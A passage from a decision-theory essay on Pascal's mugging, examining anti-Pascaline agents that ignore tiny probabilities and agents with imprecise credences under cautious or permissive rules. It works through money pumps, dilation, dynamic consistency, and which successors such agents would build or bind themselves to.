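The coupons in W6 and W7 affect each other's value. If B kept the threshold ε in W6, it would buy only the double coupon. That would give A a 0.75ε chance of a prize, which A ignores. If B also buys the weaker coupon when it is the one on sale, the chance of winning at least 1 unit rises to 1.125ε, and both purchases become worthwhile. A still values the double prize at only 1 unit, because its chance of winning 2 units is below ε. In W7, the double coupon is slightly less likely to win, so the total chance of a prize falls to 0.9ε and A wants neither coupon.

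An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would buy every coupon in all five worlds. A wants B to behave like one in W3 and W6 but makes B more cautious than A is in W4 and W7, so there is no general drift towards expected utility.

### News that matters and news that does not

Armstrong also proves a theorem about successors that, unlike B, score whole policies. Suppose the agent must build a successor that will learn whether it rained in Lima yesterday before starting work, and that the rain is irrelevant to everything the agent cares about. If only decisions matter, not the reasoning behind them, the agent is content to build a copy of itself, perhaps with a different way of breaking ties.

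The best policy might use the rain as a coin toss, with one plan for wet weather and another for dry. In the proof, the agent replaces the rain with a toss from its own source of random numbers that has the same odds. Every outcome keeps the same probability, so the new policy has the same score, but its instructions no longer depend on whether it rained. A copy that knows about the rain faces the same problem as the original and finds the same policy best. The agent therefore loses nothing by letting the copy choose.

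The theorem does not extend to relevant news. In W4, the agent's best policy is to refuse the coupon. If the coupon then comes up for sale, the agent learns that its chance of winning is 1.5ε. A copy that ran the rule again with this information would buy. The agent doesn't want that, so instead of a copy it will build a successor that refuses, such as one with a higher threshold or one that carries out the original plan.

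Armstrong calls the design stable because the agent makes a single choice by clear criteria. The plan is stable in that sense, but the agent does not want its successors to apply the rule to their own, updated beliefs. A successor could keep the rule only if it still scored policies by A's original probabilities and treated the sale of the coupon as something that might not have happened.

Such reversals would not occur if a probability below the threshold could never rise above it. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan makes an argument of this kind for AI agents. Razdan proposes a threshold at least as high as the agent's credence that its own reasoning or perception is badly defective, which might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less. If the agent sees apparent evidence for a hypothesis even less likely, a defect is the better explanation, so the evidence should never make the agent take the hypothesis seriously.

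This is plausible for magic powers but not for ordinary chance. A lottery ticket that must match twelve digits has a 10⁻¹² chance of winning. If the first three digits match, the chance rises to one in a billion, which is above the threshold. This match happens about once in 1,000 draws, so the agent has no reason to suspect a malfunction. The proposed threshold is also so low that an agent with unbounded utility would count the mugger's one-in-a-billion chance and pay. Razdan applies the threshold to one decision at a time and leaves sequences of decisions to future work.

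### After the agent has chosen

Christiano's main objection to the design concerned what utility means, but he also suspected that it would lead to intransitive preferences. He described an agent that prefers a 50 per cent chance of *B* to *A*, and a 50 per cent chance of *C* to *B*, and so on through the alphabet, but prefers *A* to a tiny chance of *Z*. Armstrong replied that transitivity is not a problem because, once the agent has chosen its policy, it is a "standard expected utility maximiser" for the clipped utility function.

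He is right about transitivity, because the rule ranks policies by a single score, and such a ranking cannot be circular. Suppose each prize in Christiano's series is worth three times the one before, starting from 1 unit for certain. After nine steps, the agent has a one-in-512 chance of 19,683 units, which scores about 38. After ten, its chance is one in 1,024, which is below the threshold, so the score drops to zero. The agent therefore stops at the ninth step. This violates Independence, because the agent would take the tenth trade if it were certain to have the ninth prize to exchange.

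But Armstrong's reason is mistaken. Suppose the agent has only two policies and cannot randomise. Policy *M* yields 10 units with probability 2ε, while policy *N* yields 10 with probability 0.9ε and 1 with probability 12ε. The cap is 10 for *M*, because its chance of yielding 10 is more than ε, but only 1 for *N*, whose chance of yielding 10 is too low.

| Policy | Score under its own cap | Score with the cap at 10 | Score with the cap at 1 |
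|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | 20ε | 20ε | 2ε |
| *N* | 12.9ε | 21ε | 12.9ε |

The agent chooses *M*. But a standard maximiser of the utility function clipped for *M* would choose *N*, which scores 21ε with the cap at 10. If the agent turned itself into that maximiser while it could still switch, it would end up with *N*, which it had scored at 12.9ε, below its score for *M*, so it has a reason not to make the change. *N* wins if either cap is applied to both policies, and *M* wins only because the rule applies a different cap to each.

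Randomising doesn't remove the disagreement. If the agent follows *M* with probability 1/10 and *N* otherwise, its chance of getting 10 units is 1.01ε, just enough to keep the cap at 10, and the mixture scores 20.9ε. The score rises as the agent follows *M* less often, until at one time in 11 the cap falls to 1, so there is no best mixture. But with the cap at 10, *N* alone still beats every mixture.

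The remark fails even worse for the policy of refusing the mugger, which leaves the agent with 100 units for certain. The cap and the floor are both 100, so the clipped function assigns 100 to every outcome. An agent maximising this function would not care whether it paid the mugger or burned all its money. Armstrong's agent refuses because it compared the two policies, each with its own cap and floor, and then kept to the better one.

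### Two ways to evade the threshold

One commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* suggests that the agent could cheat by creating a subagent that acts as an "insurance company". It would hold a small reserve of utility, such as a few paperclips, and use it to buy unlikely rewards from the other subagents at roughly their fair value. A subagent that finds a one-in-a-million chance of a million units could then sell it for about 1 unit, so it would no longer ignore such chances. The commenter thinks this would in effect reduce ε to zero.

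But the insurer only moves utility from one part of the agent's organisation to another. In W1, B could buy the coupon and sell it to the insurer, but A would still have only a 0.75ε chance of a prize and would count the purchase as a loss. In W3, the insurer would hold two coupons with a combined chance of about 1.5ε, which A would welcome. The insurer gives A another way to make B accept chances that A already wanted, but it doesn't make A value a chance that is still too small after pooling.

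The same commenter claims that the agent would always profit by building a successor with a threshold of ε/2, handing over its resources and shutting itself down. Another reader answers that the successor would pursue higher utility by taking risks that the original would not. This happens in W1, where the successor would count the 0.75ε chance and buy the coupon. The mistake costs only a millionth of a unit there, but if the coupon paid a million units, the successor would give up almost 750 units for it, and A would count the whole amount as a loss. The commenter's claim holds in W3 and W6, where B needs a lower threshold.

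### Small risks that add up

A third objection on the same page concerns a self-driving car that ignores risks below one in 10,000. It often overtakes by pulling into the oncoming lane, and after about 10,000 such manoeuvres, which might take a few years, it has a horrific accident. If the risk each time is just under one in 10,000, the chance of at least one accident in 10,000 manoeuvres is about 63 per cent.

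Many risks are small on each occasion but large in total. *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Doing this once a day for eighty years would carry about a 20 per cent chance. The Forum's entry on *Pascal’s Mugging* points out that a one-in-100 risk of existential catastrophe per century is also a one-in-5.2-billion risk per minute, so whether an agent ignores the risk may depend only on the time period used to describe it.

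*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends thresholds, uses the example of a seatbelt. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, or roughly one in 500 million per mile. A driver who ignores any risk below one in 100 million and decides again at each mile would travel the whole way without a seatbelt, although he would have worn it if he had considered the journey as a whole. The essay recommends adding up the risk first and choosing a policy for the total, since the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100.

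An anti-Pascaline agent does add up the risks across its policy, but it ignores the total if it is below ε. In the smoke alarm example, disconnecting the alarm for a night brings a 0.0008 chance of death, and connecting it brings a 0.002 chance of lost sleep. If the agent's policy covers one night, it disconnects the alarm. If the policy covers a year, disconnecting the alarm every night would bring about a 25 per cent chance of death, which the agent counts. Its best policy is to disconnect the alarm on about one night and connect it on the rest, because it ignores a total risk of 0.0008. Similarly, the self-driving car would make one dangerous manoeuvre out of the 10,000.

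The allowance disappears if the agent faces enough unavoidable risk of something equally bad. The road-crossing estimate assumes that looking makes crossing a hundred times safer. Over a year, a pedestrian who always looks has about a 0.00003 chance of injury, so an agent with a one-year policy could skip looking about 120 times without exceeding its threshold. Over eighty years, even the careful pedestrian has about a 0.0023 chance of injury. That puts injury outside the part of the distribution that the agent ignores, so the agent counts every careless crossing at its full expected harm. Similarly, a whole life carries a one-in-100 chance of death on the road, so an agent with a lifelong policy would count every other risk of death, however small. This is the design's most attractive feature, and it means nobody has to decide whether cycling and driving belong in the same group of risks.

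Small chances of gain accumulate too. If B can buy 10,000 independent coupons, each with a 0.75ε chance of paying 1 unit, A caps the total at 17 units and values the coupons at 7.499, against an ordinary expected value of 7.5. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider a larger series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value every time. The coupons illustrate why, but the mugger's offer is so unlikely to pay that the agent would need about a million independent offers before it counted the trillion at all. The LessWrong post *On maximising expected value* suggests being risk-averse until an event is likely to occur at least once, with a probability of perhaps more than a half. For a one-in-a-billion chance, that would take nearly 700 million repetitions.

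In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues for ignoring very small probabilities because people who maximise expected utility may needlessly end up poor and close to death. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* reports that he also thinks an agent should evaluate repeated decisions together, but declines to say how. With his own threshold of one in 2 quadrillion, evaluating them together makes little difference. Somebody who made a million decisions in a lifetime, and ignored a risk just below that threshold each time, would run a total risk of only one in 2 billion. But his threshold is too low to stop our mugger. A threshold just above one in a billion would stop the mugger, but the total ignored risk could then reach one in 1,000. With a threshold of 0.001, the same number of ignored risks would make disaster almost certain.

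Risks can also accumulate across agents. In one of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits, although a joint effort would almost certainly have succeeded. If the operators were subagents of a single anti-Pascaline agent, that agent would lower their thresholds, as in W3, but independent operators have nobody to do this for them. Each could decide based on the whole group's chance of success, but Kosonen objects that what one operator ought to do would then depend on how many others there are, even if they are far away and beyond the operator's influence.

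### Where the policy begins

An agent that adds up its risks needs a starting point for the count. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes an agent that is repeatedly offered a trade of its current prospect for one with a slightly smaller chance of a vastly greater prize. The agent ignores each small drop in probability until the total drop since the first trade exceeds its threshold, and it refuses any prospect whose own probability is below the threshold. If it forgot the earlier trades and restarted the count, it could ignore every drop.

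The anti-Pascaline agent's starting point determines which events are still uncertain when it scores its policies. Suppose it starts with 100 units and a 0.0005 chance of being in a house below an unstable slope. There, it has an even chance of losing everything unless it pays 1 unit to move. Staying has a 0.00025 chance of losing everything, and moving has a 0.0005 chance of costing 1 unit. Both chances are below the threshold, so both policies score 100.

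If the agent learns that it is in the house, its plan gives it no reason to pay 1 unit to avoid an even chance of ruin. An agent that began its policy after the discovery would move at once. Breaking the tie by ordinary expected utility would also make the first agent move, but the same tiebreaker can lead it to pay a mugger it was just as unlikely to meet. A longer policy would help if it included more than a 0.001 chance of ruin from other causes, because ruin would then count in full.

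A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests a way to decide which choices to group together. If he talks himself out of wearing a seatbelt today, he could use the same reasoning on later journeys, so he should count the risks on those journeys as consequences of today's decision. He doubts that he has nearly as much influence over humanity's strategy for reducing existential risk, so he sees less reason to count everybody else's efforts with his own. On this view, a policy should cover the choices that the agent's present reasoning affects. That is a sensible limit on which choices to include, but it doesn't determine when the agent should have started, because present reasoning can't affect past choices.

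The agent's own rule doesn't settle the question either. Suppose two agents with the same utility function and the same ε face W4. The one switched on before it is known whether the coupon will be for sale plans to refuse it, while the one switched on afterwards plans to buy it. If each could bind itself, it would bind itself to its own plan, and neither would have any reason to adopt the other's starting point.

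## Imprecise credences with a cautious rule

The anti-Pascaline agent changes its mind when a small probability crosses a threshold, but an agent with imprecise credences can do so even about an ordinary bet on a coin. Under the cautious rule, it judges the bet by its lowest expected utility, which can fall no matter what the agent learns. If the agent expects this, it has a reason to avoid the information or to commit to a choice before receiving it.

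Economists call the underlying attitude *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for betting on known chances over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961 with examples about urns. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than on either colour from the second. No single credence can explain this, because someone who thinks red is unlikely in the second urn should want to bet on black from it. The cautious rule can explain it. If the agent's credence in red from the second urn runs from 0.2 to 0.8, a bet of 100 units on either colour has a lowest expected utility of 20, against 50 for the first urn.

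### News worth paying to avoid

Suppose an agent has a bet that pays 100 units if a fair coin lands heads (H). Let U be the proposition that there is life on some distant planet. The agent has so little evidence about U that its credences in U range from 0.2 to 0.8. Every credence function in the agent's set treats H and U as independent.

Someone will now tell the agent, for free, whether H and U match, meaning that both are true or both are false. The agent will not learn which. It can then sell its bet for 30 units.

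A function that gives U a probability of *u* gives a probability of *u*/2 to both being true and (1 − *u*)/2 to both being false, so the chance of a match is 1/2 whatever *u* is. If they match, the coin landed heads exactly when there is life on the planet, so the probability of heads becomes *u*. If they differ, it becomes 1 − *u*. Either answer widens the agent's credence in heads from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.2 to 0.8, which philosophers call *dilation*. This cannot happen to an agent with a single credence, because a rise after one answer must be balanced by a fall after the other.

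The bet is worth 50 to the agent before the news and 20 after either answer, so the agent will sell it for 30 once it hears the news. Without the news, it would have turned the 30 down. An agent that predicts all this will give up as much as 20 units to avoid free information. It would rather bind itself to keep the bet, if it can do so without giving up any units, because the bet is then worth the full 50 and the news can't lead it to sell.

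Less far-sighted agents lose money instead. Suppose a naive agent starts with 31 units and no bet. It buys the bet for 31 because it values it at 50 and expects to keep it. Then it hears the news and sells the bet for 30. A myopic agent does the same, and both end up one unit poorer however the coin landed.

### A pump for any ambiguity-averse agent

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, argue that the trouble extends far beyond rules that look only at the minimum. Their argument doesn't mention sets of probabilities. It starts from an agent that prefers a bet on H to the same bet on U, and also prefers a bet *against* H to the same bet against U. The agent in the example has both preferences, because it values both bets on the coin at 50 and both bets on the planet at 20.

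They make four main assumptions about this agent.

- Its preferences are complete and transitive, and stay so when it learns something. Its ranking of the outcomes themselves doesn't change.
- Once it has learned something, it compares options only by what they yield in the possibilities that remain. Elga and Gustafsson call this Learning Elimination.
- A penalty always makes an option worse, but a small enough penalty doesn't overturn a strict preference.
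- It is a sophisticated chooser.

The proof depends on what the agent would prefer if it learned that H and U differ. It might then prefer betting against H to betting on H. When H and U differ, a bet on U pays in exactly the same cases as a bet against H, so the agent would also prefer the bet on U to the bet on H. If it learned instead that H and U match, the bets on H and U would pay in the same cases, and it would be indifferent between them. So the agent initially prefers the bet on H to the bet on U, but would find the bet on U at least as good whether it learned that H and U differ or that they match.

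The other possibility is that, on learning that H and U differ in truth value, the agent finds a bet on H at least as good as a bet against H. A bet against U then pays exactly when a bet on H does, so it is also at least as good as a bet against H. If the agent instead learns that H and U match, the bets against U and against H are equivalent. Whichever it learns, the agent again loses an original preference, this time for betting against H over betting against U.

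Elga and Gustafsson turn the reversal into a money pump by adding small penalties. With the numbers above, the agent starts with the bet on the coin minus a penalty of 1 unit, which is worth 49. It can accept a second unit of penalty to avoid hearing the news. If it declines, it will hear whether H and U match and can then swap its bet for one on U with no penalty. Whichever answer it hears, it would value both bets at 20 before the penalty, so it would swap to escape the penalty. But before hearing the news it values the bet on U at only 20, so it accepts the second penalty and keeps a bet worth 48, when it could have kept 49 by turning down every offer.

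Earlier arguments of this kind often assumed that an agent expects to choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally, which is a questionable expectation. In this pump, the agent only has to predict its behaviour at points it can reach without a mistake. The argument's assumptions still exclude agents with incomplete preferences and resolute agents that keep the bet because they planned to.

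Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that exploitability doesn't establish irrationality without further argument. An agent that can edit itself doesn't need that argument, because it only has to notice that it would score some other version of itself higher.

### Scoring the whole policy

The agent in the coin example has four policies for what to do after the news.

| Policy | Expected utility if U has probability *u* | Lowest |
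|---|---|---|
| Keep the bet after either answer | 50 | 50 |
| Sell after either answer | 30 | 30 |
| Sell only if H and U match | 65 − 50*u* | 25 |
| Sell only if they differ | 15 + 50*u* | 25 |

If the agent applies the cautious rule once, to this list, it chooses to keep the bet. A low value of *u* makes the bet poor after a match but good after a mismatch, and a high value does the reverse. The agent evaluates both halves of the policy with the same function, so gains in one half offset losses in the other. After the news arrives, only one half remains, and the agent evaluates it with whichever function is worst for that half.

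The natural successor is therefore an agent that scores complete policies by the original set of credences and carries out the best one. Like the anti-Pascaline agent, it doesn't want its later self to apply the rule again to updated beliefs. It also has the same problem about where a policy begins, since an agent switched on just after the news would sell the bet for 30.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with any credence in U between 0.3 and 0.7, such as 0.5, would also keep the bet after either answer. The cautious agent scores each of these maximisers at 50, the same as the successor that scores policies. More generally, if the agent's set of credences has no gaps and the agent can randomise, the minimax theorem of game theory implies, under mild conditions, that its best policy is also best for a maximiser with some single credence from the set, though the maximiser may need to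 break ties in the right way. So the agent could turn itself into a maximiser and lose nothing. But it would have to choose the maximiser's credence to suit the decisions it expects to face, not because the evidence supports it.

### What economists have tried

Economists were trying to reconcile ambiguity aversion with dynamic consistency long before Elga and Gustafsson's paper. One approach restricts the set of credences, and another changes how the agent updates them.

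Epstein and Schneider (2003) take the first approach in *Recursive multiple-priors*. They prove that an agent that applies the cautious rule at every stage and updates each function in its set by Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent exactly when the set is *rectangular*. Each function combines probabilities for what the agent will learn next with conditional probabilities given each thing it might learn. A set is rectangular if combining these parts from different functions always gives a function that is also in the set.

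The set in the coin example isn't rectangular. It contains a function on which heads has a probability of 0.2 after a match, and another on which heads has a probability of 0.2 after a mismatch, but none on which both are true. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to add that combination, and its credence in heads then runs from 0.2 to 0.8 before it has heard anything. The bet is then worth 20 to the agent from the start, so it would sell the bet for 30 straight away and has no reason to avoid the news.

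The agent has become consistent by ceasing to believe that the coin is fair. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* describes how, in general, an agent that makes its set rectangular may have to adopt probabilities that its objective information excludes. Epstein and Schneider show a similar effect in one of Ellsberg's examples, where enlarging the set reverses the preference that ambiguity aversion was meant to explain. They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings but natural in many economic models, where people form beliefs one step at a time.

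Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the agent were going to learn whether U is true, its original set would already be rectangular, because the coin would remain fair after either answer. An agent that doesn't know what it will learn next can't tell which functions to add to its set.

The original agent would not choose to become Epstein and Schneider's agent because, by its own credences, binding itself to keep the bet scores 50, while a successor that sells the bet for 30 scores 30.

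Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep the initial set of probability functions but change how the agent updates it. After the news, the agent discards enough functions that its planned choice still looks best. In the coin example it planned to keep the bet, so after a match it drops every function that gives U a probability below 0.3, and values the bet at 30 or more. After a mismatch, it drops every function that gives U a probability above 0.7. This agent behaves like the successor that scores whole policies, and the original agent would willingly adopt its rule.

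The drawback is that the agent's beliefs depend on what it can buy and sell. If the offer for the bet had been 40 instead of 30, the agent would have had to drop every function below 0.4 after a match, even though an offer for a bet on a coin is not evidence of life on another planet.

Hanany and Klibanoff show that the cautious rule cannot avoid the dependence, and an example with an urn illustrates it. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent's credence in red runs from 1/4 to 5/12. A ball is drawn, and the agent will learn whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent can choose a bet that pays 36 units if the ball is black, a bet that pays 36 if it is red, or 19 units for certain. In one version, a yellow ball pays nothing, and the agent plans to bet on black. In the other, a yellow ball pays 36, and the agent plans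 to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of 2/3.

Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same choices in both versions. To stick to its plans, it needs credences in black of at least 19/36 in the first version and at most 17/36 in the second. The same observation therefore leaves it with two sets of credences that do not overlap, depending on what it would have received if the ball had been yellow.

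Even this achieves only a weak kind of consistency, in which the best available plan remains best. Hanany and Klibanoff consider three stronger requirements, including that the agent also keep its ranking of the plans it rejected, and prove that none of their candidate rules can meet any of the three. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms that make such updating easy to carry out, but the results still depend on the available options or the original plan.

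Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think these difficulties discredit ambiguity aversion itself. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they argue that a naive agent makes choices that leave it worse off in every case, a sophisticated one avoids information, and one that follows Hanany and Klibanoff adjusts its beliefs to fit its plans. They add that an agent that sticks to its plans lets sunk costs affect its decisions.

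Their example uses the same urn, but now the agent's credence in red runs from 0 to 2/3. If the ball is not yellow, the agent will choose between 10 units on black and 10 on red. Beforehand, it can spend 3 units so that a yellow ball also pays 10. If it spends the money, its best plan is to bet on red, with a lowest expected utility of about 3.67. If it doesn't, its best plan is to bet on black, with a lowest expected utility of about 3.33. So it spends the 3 units and bets on red. At a price of 3.50, it would keep its money and bet on black. Yet once it knows that the ball is not yellow, the two situations differ only in whether it has already spent the money.

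This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The agent that scores whole policies has given up that principle, much like the agent that pays in counterfactual mugging. The policy-scoring agent bets on red because red and yellow together formed a hedge, and the 3 units matter only because they bought the yellow half of it. An agent that abandoned the plan would do worse by the standard it used to make the plan, which is also the standard it would use to design a successor.

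Al-Najjar and Weinstein contrast an ambiguity-averse agent that avoids information with a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes. The smoker is protecting himself from a craving he can't reason away, whereas the agent is protecting itself from its own way of modelling uncertainty, which it is free to change. They expect a sophisticated agent that noticed this to give up ambiguity aversion. The minimax theorem partly supports them, because the agent can become a maximiser with a suitable credence at no loss. But it would choose that credence by the cautious rule, so the credence would still reflect its caution.

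### Promises and threats

The cautious rule handles a simple promise equally well before and after self-modification. An agent whose credences in the promise range from zero to one in a billion still refuses to pay 5 units for a promised trillion. Repeated offers don't make this agent give in, though they can make an agent with a threshold do so. If one credence function in the set assigns probability 1 to every mugger lying, paying a million of them has a lowest expected utility of −5 million.

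A lower end of exactly zero has its own drawback, which is that evidence can't raise it. The agent will keep refusing however much the mugger does to prove himself, provided that the function assigning zero allows some other explanation for what he does. If the lower end is one in a quadrillion instead, evidence can move it. Suppose the mugger produces a sign that is certain if he is honest and has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing if he isn't. The agent's credences would then range from about one in a billion to about one in 1,000, and it would pay for the trillion. It would also plan in advance to pay if it saw the sign, whereas in the similar case with a threshold, the agent bound itself to disregard the evidence.

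The cautious rule does not protect the agent against threats. Suppose the mugger demands 5 units and threatens to inflict a loss of 10¹⁵ if the agent refuses. The agent's credences that he would carry out the threat again range from zero to one in a billion, and it is sure that paying would keep it safe. The expected utility of refusing then ranges from −1,000,000 to 0, while that of paying is −5. Because the rule compares the lowest expected utilities, the agent pays, and it would have paid almost a million.

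No maximiser with a credence from the same set would pay more than this agent, and most would pay less. For example, one with a credence of one in 100 billion would pay at most 10,000. The agent uses only the lowest credence in its range to evaluate a promise and only the highest to evaluate a threat. Widening the range to express greater doubt about the mugger can therefore make the agent easier to threaten. This is a serious gap because Yudkowsky's original mugger made a threat.

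Self-modification doesn't remove this vulnerability. The agent scores a successor that would refuse at −1,000,000 and one that would pay at −5. If it feared that it might later refuse, it would bind itself to pay. It would also reject a successor with a floor on its utility, for the same reason. An agent that already had a floor of −1,000 would value the worst case at a loss of only a millionth of a unit and refuse, but then the bound would be protecting it, and the cautious rule would not be needed.

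The agent might consider dangers of paying, such as a hidden power that punishes people who give in to muggers. If its highest credence in a loss of 10¹⁵ is one in a billion whether it pays or refuses, the two worst cases differ only by the 5 units it would pay, so it refuses. But the two credences must match almost exactly. If the mugger's words raise the highest credence in the loss from refusing to 1.1 in a billion, refusing looks about 100,000 units worse and the agent pays.

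Dilation gives a mugger another way to exploit the agent, even when the agent knows exactly how likely he is to be honest. Suppose that chance is one in a billion and the mugger threatens a loss of a billion units. Refusing then has an expected loss of 1 unit, so the agent won't pay 5. Now the mugger offers to reveal whether his honesty matches some unrelated proposition, in which the agent's credences run from 0.001 to 0.999. After either answer, the agent's highest credence in the threat is about one in a million. The lowest expected utility of refusing is now about −1,000, so the agent pays.

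| Agent | Response to the demand for 5 units |
|---|---|
| Applies the cautious rule to each decision | Refuses at first, then pays after either answer |
| Has a rectangular set, as Epstein and Schneider require | Pays from the start |
| Scores whole policies, or updates as Hanany and Klibanoff propose | Refuses throughout |

Binding helps here, because refusing regardless of what the mugger reveals loses only 1 unit in expectation under every probability function. Binding can have the opposite effect when the mugger makes a promise. If the same mugger promises a trillion units, the agent values his offer at 1,000 before the revelation and at about 1 afterwards. It would refuse after the revelation, but if it could bind itself beforehand, it would bind itself to pay.

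Scoring whole policies can even lead the agent to pay for a promise that it would refuse if that were the only offer and its credence went as low as zero. In one example, two muggers work for the same boss, so either both are honest or both are frauds, and the agent's credence that they are honest ranges from zero to one in a billion. A coin toss decides which mugger it will meet. One promises 10¹⁵ units for a payment of 1. The other threatens a loss of 10¹⁵ unless the agent pays 5.

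| Policy | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|
| Refuse both | −500,000 |
| Pay only the mugger who threatens | −2.5 |
| Pay both | −3 |
| Pay only the mugger who promises | −0.5 |

Before the coin is tossed, the cautious rule favours the last policy, which is to defy the mugger who threatens and pay the one who promises. If the muggers are honest, the possible gain on one side of the coin offsets the possible loss on the other, and if they are frauds, the agent has risked only 1 unit. Once the coin has landed, the rule favours the opposite choice in each case, so the agent would give in to the threat and refuse the promise. The agent therefore binds itself to the policy before the toss.

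## Imprecise credences with a permissive rule

An agent that follows the cautious rule acts on its worst case, so it turns down a mugger's promise but gives in to his threat. Under the permissive rule, the agent may take any option unless some alternative is better under every probability function in its set.

An agent whose credence in the mugger runs from zero to one in a billion may therefore either pay 5 units for a promised trillion or refuse. If the mugger instead threatens a loss of 10¹⁵, refusing is better than paying at a credence of zero and worse at one in a billion, so the agent may again do either, whereas the cautious agent must pay.

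The agent has the same freedom when it edits itself. A maximiser with zero credence in the promise would refuse to pay, and one with a credence of one in a billion would pay. Each does best under one of the agent's credence functions, so the agent may build either. It would also approve of an unchanged successor, so it is reflectively consistent here but not reflectively stable, like the satisficer that may build a maximiser.

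The change is hard to undo, because the maximiser that pays would score a successor 995 units lower than itself if that successor refused to pay. Suppose the permissive agent reconsiders its design every day and has a 1 per cent chance each time of turning itself into a maximiser. After a year, the chance that it still has its original rule is below 3 per cent.

### Two bets that guarantee a gain

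In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise credences. In his example, an agent's credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10 to 80 per cent. Someone offers the agent two bets, one right after the other. The agent knows that both are coming and that its opinion about the rain will not change between them.

| Bets taken | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected gain |
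|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The permissive rule makes each bet optional when considered on its own. The agent may therefore refuse A, then refuse B, and end up with nothing when it could have had $5 for certain. Elga finds it absurd to call this rational, though he admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

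The cautious rule escapes the objection, as Elga acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A cautious agent that looks ahead sees that it will take B if it takes A, to remove the risk of losing, and will refuse B if it refuses A. It therefore compares $5 with nothing and takes both. Looking ahead does not help the permissive agent in the same way, because it may still refuse B after taking A.

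Whether or not Elga is right about rationality, an agent that can edit itself may want to change. Suppose it expects to toss a coin to decide whether to take each bet. Its expected gain is then $2.50, however likely rain is, while a successor that takes both bets gains $5. The successor does better under every probability function in the agent's set, so the agent's rule doesn't permit it to stay as it is, and the agent isn't even reflectively consistent in this case.

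The agent still has a wide choice of replacements. A maximiser takes only A if its credence in rain is below 40 per cent, only B if it is above 60 per cent, and both if it is in between. None of these policies is worse than another under every function. The agent could also keep its imprecise credences and apply the permissive rule once to the four rows of the table. This would rule out only the last row.

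### Buying a promise and selling it back

A permissive agent can also accept a sure loss. The simplest money pump that Gustafsson discusses for incomplete preferences needs an option A, a slightly worse version A−, and an option B that the agent does not rank against either. Let A be 5 units, A− be 4 units, and B be a ticket that entitles its owner to whatever the mugger delivers.

1. At the first node, the agent has 5 units and can swap them for the ticket. The ticket is worth between 0 and 1,000, so the agent may buy it.
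2. At the second node, the mugger offers to buy the ticket back for 4 units. The agent may accept that too.

If it does both, it loses 1 unit and gains nothing. Starting with 100 units, it could repeat this 96 times before it had too little left to buy another ticket, and the mugger would have made 96 units without performing any magic.

This pump does not force the agent to lose, since it may keep the ticket or never buy it. Gustafsson nevertheless argues that buying it is irrational. An agent that buys the ticket for 5 units and sells it back for 4 has acted irrationally somewhere. The mistake must have been the purchase, because when the agent sold the ticket it did not prefer the ticket to 4 units, and the 5 units it had paid were a sunk cost. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent later does, so the agent should decline the ticket even if it would have kept it.

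Gustafsson constructs a longer pump that catches an agent precisely because it takes this precaution, even though the precaution sounds sensible for anyone dealing with a mugger. With the mugger's ticket, the pump runs as follows.

1. Pay 1 unit to end the dealings, or go on.
2. Pay 2 units to end them, or go on.
3. Buy the ticket for 5 units, or go on.
4. Buy the ticket for 6 units, or keep everything.

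The agent reasons backwards from node 4, where it may either buy the ticket for 6 units or decline. At node 3 it would buy the ticket for 5 as a precaution, because going on might mean paying 6 and could not lead to anything it prefers to having the ticket for 5. At node 2 it may therefore either lose 2 units or go on and buy the ticket for 5. At node 1 it pays 1 unit, even though it could have declined all four offers for free, because going on might mean losing 2 and could not lead to anything it prefers to losing 1.

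Before node 1, the agent scores itself at −1 and a successor that declines everything at 0, under every function. It therefore has a reason to bind itself. But it may bind itself to buy the ticket at node 3 instead, which is worth between −5 and 995 and so is not worse than declining under every function. The pump gives it a reason to change but no reason to become an agent that refuses. (The pump that Elga and Gustafsson built for ambiguity-averse agents assumes complete preferences, so it does not apply here.)

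### Letting earlier choices restrict later ones

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes a policy that blocks both pumps. The agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it has given up 5 units for the ticket, it will not sell the ticket for 4. In the longer pump, it will not pay 2 units after declining to pay 1, or 6 after declining to pay 5, so it no longer has anything to take precautions against.

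Thornley also shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent has turned down *X*, and the policy now forbids *Y*, which is worse than *X*, and leaves only *Z*, which is worse than *Y*. By transitivity, *Z* is also worse than *X*. Both options are therefore worse than *X*, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken *X*.

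The policy gives only slight protection against mugging. An agent that has refused to buy the ticket for 5 units cannot later pay 6 for the same ticket. But if the mugger doubles his promise, the new ticket is no worse than the old one under at least one function, so the agent may buy it.

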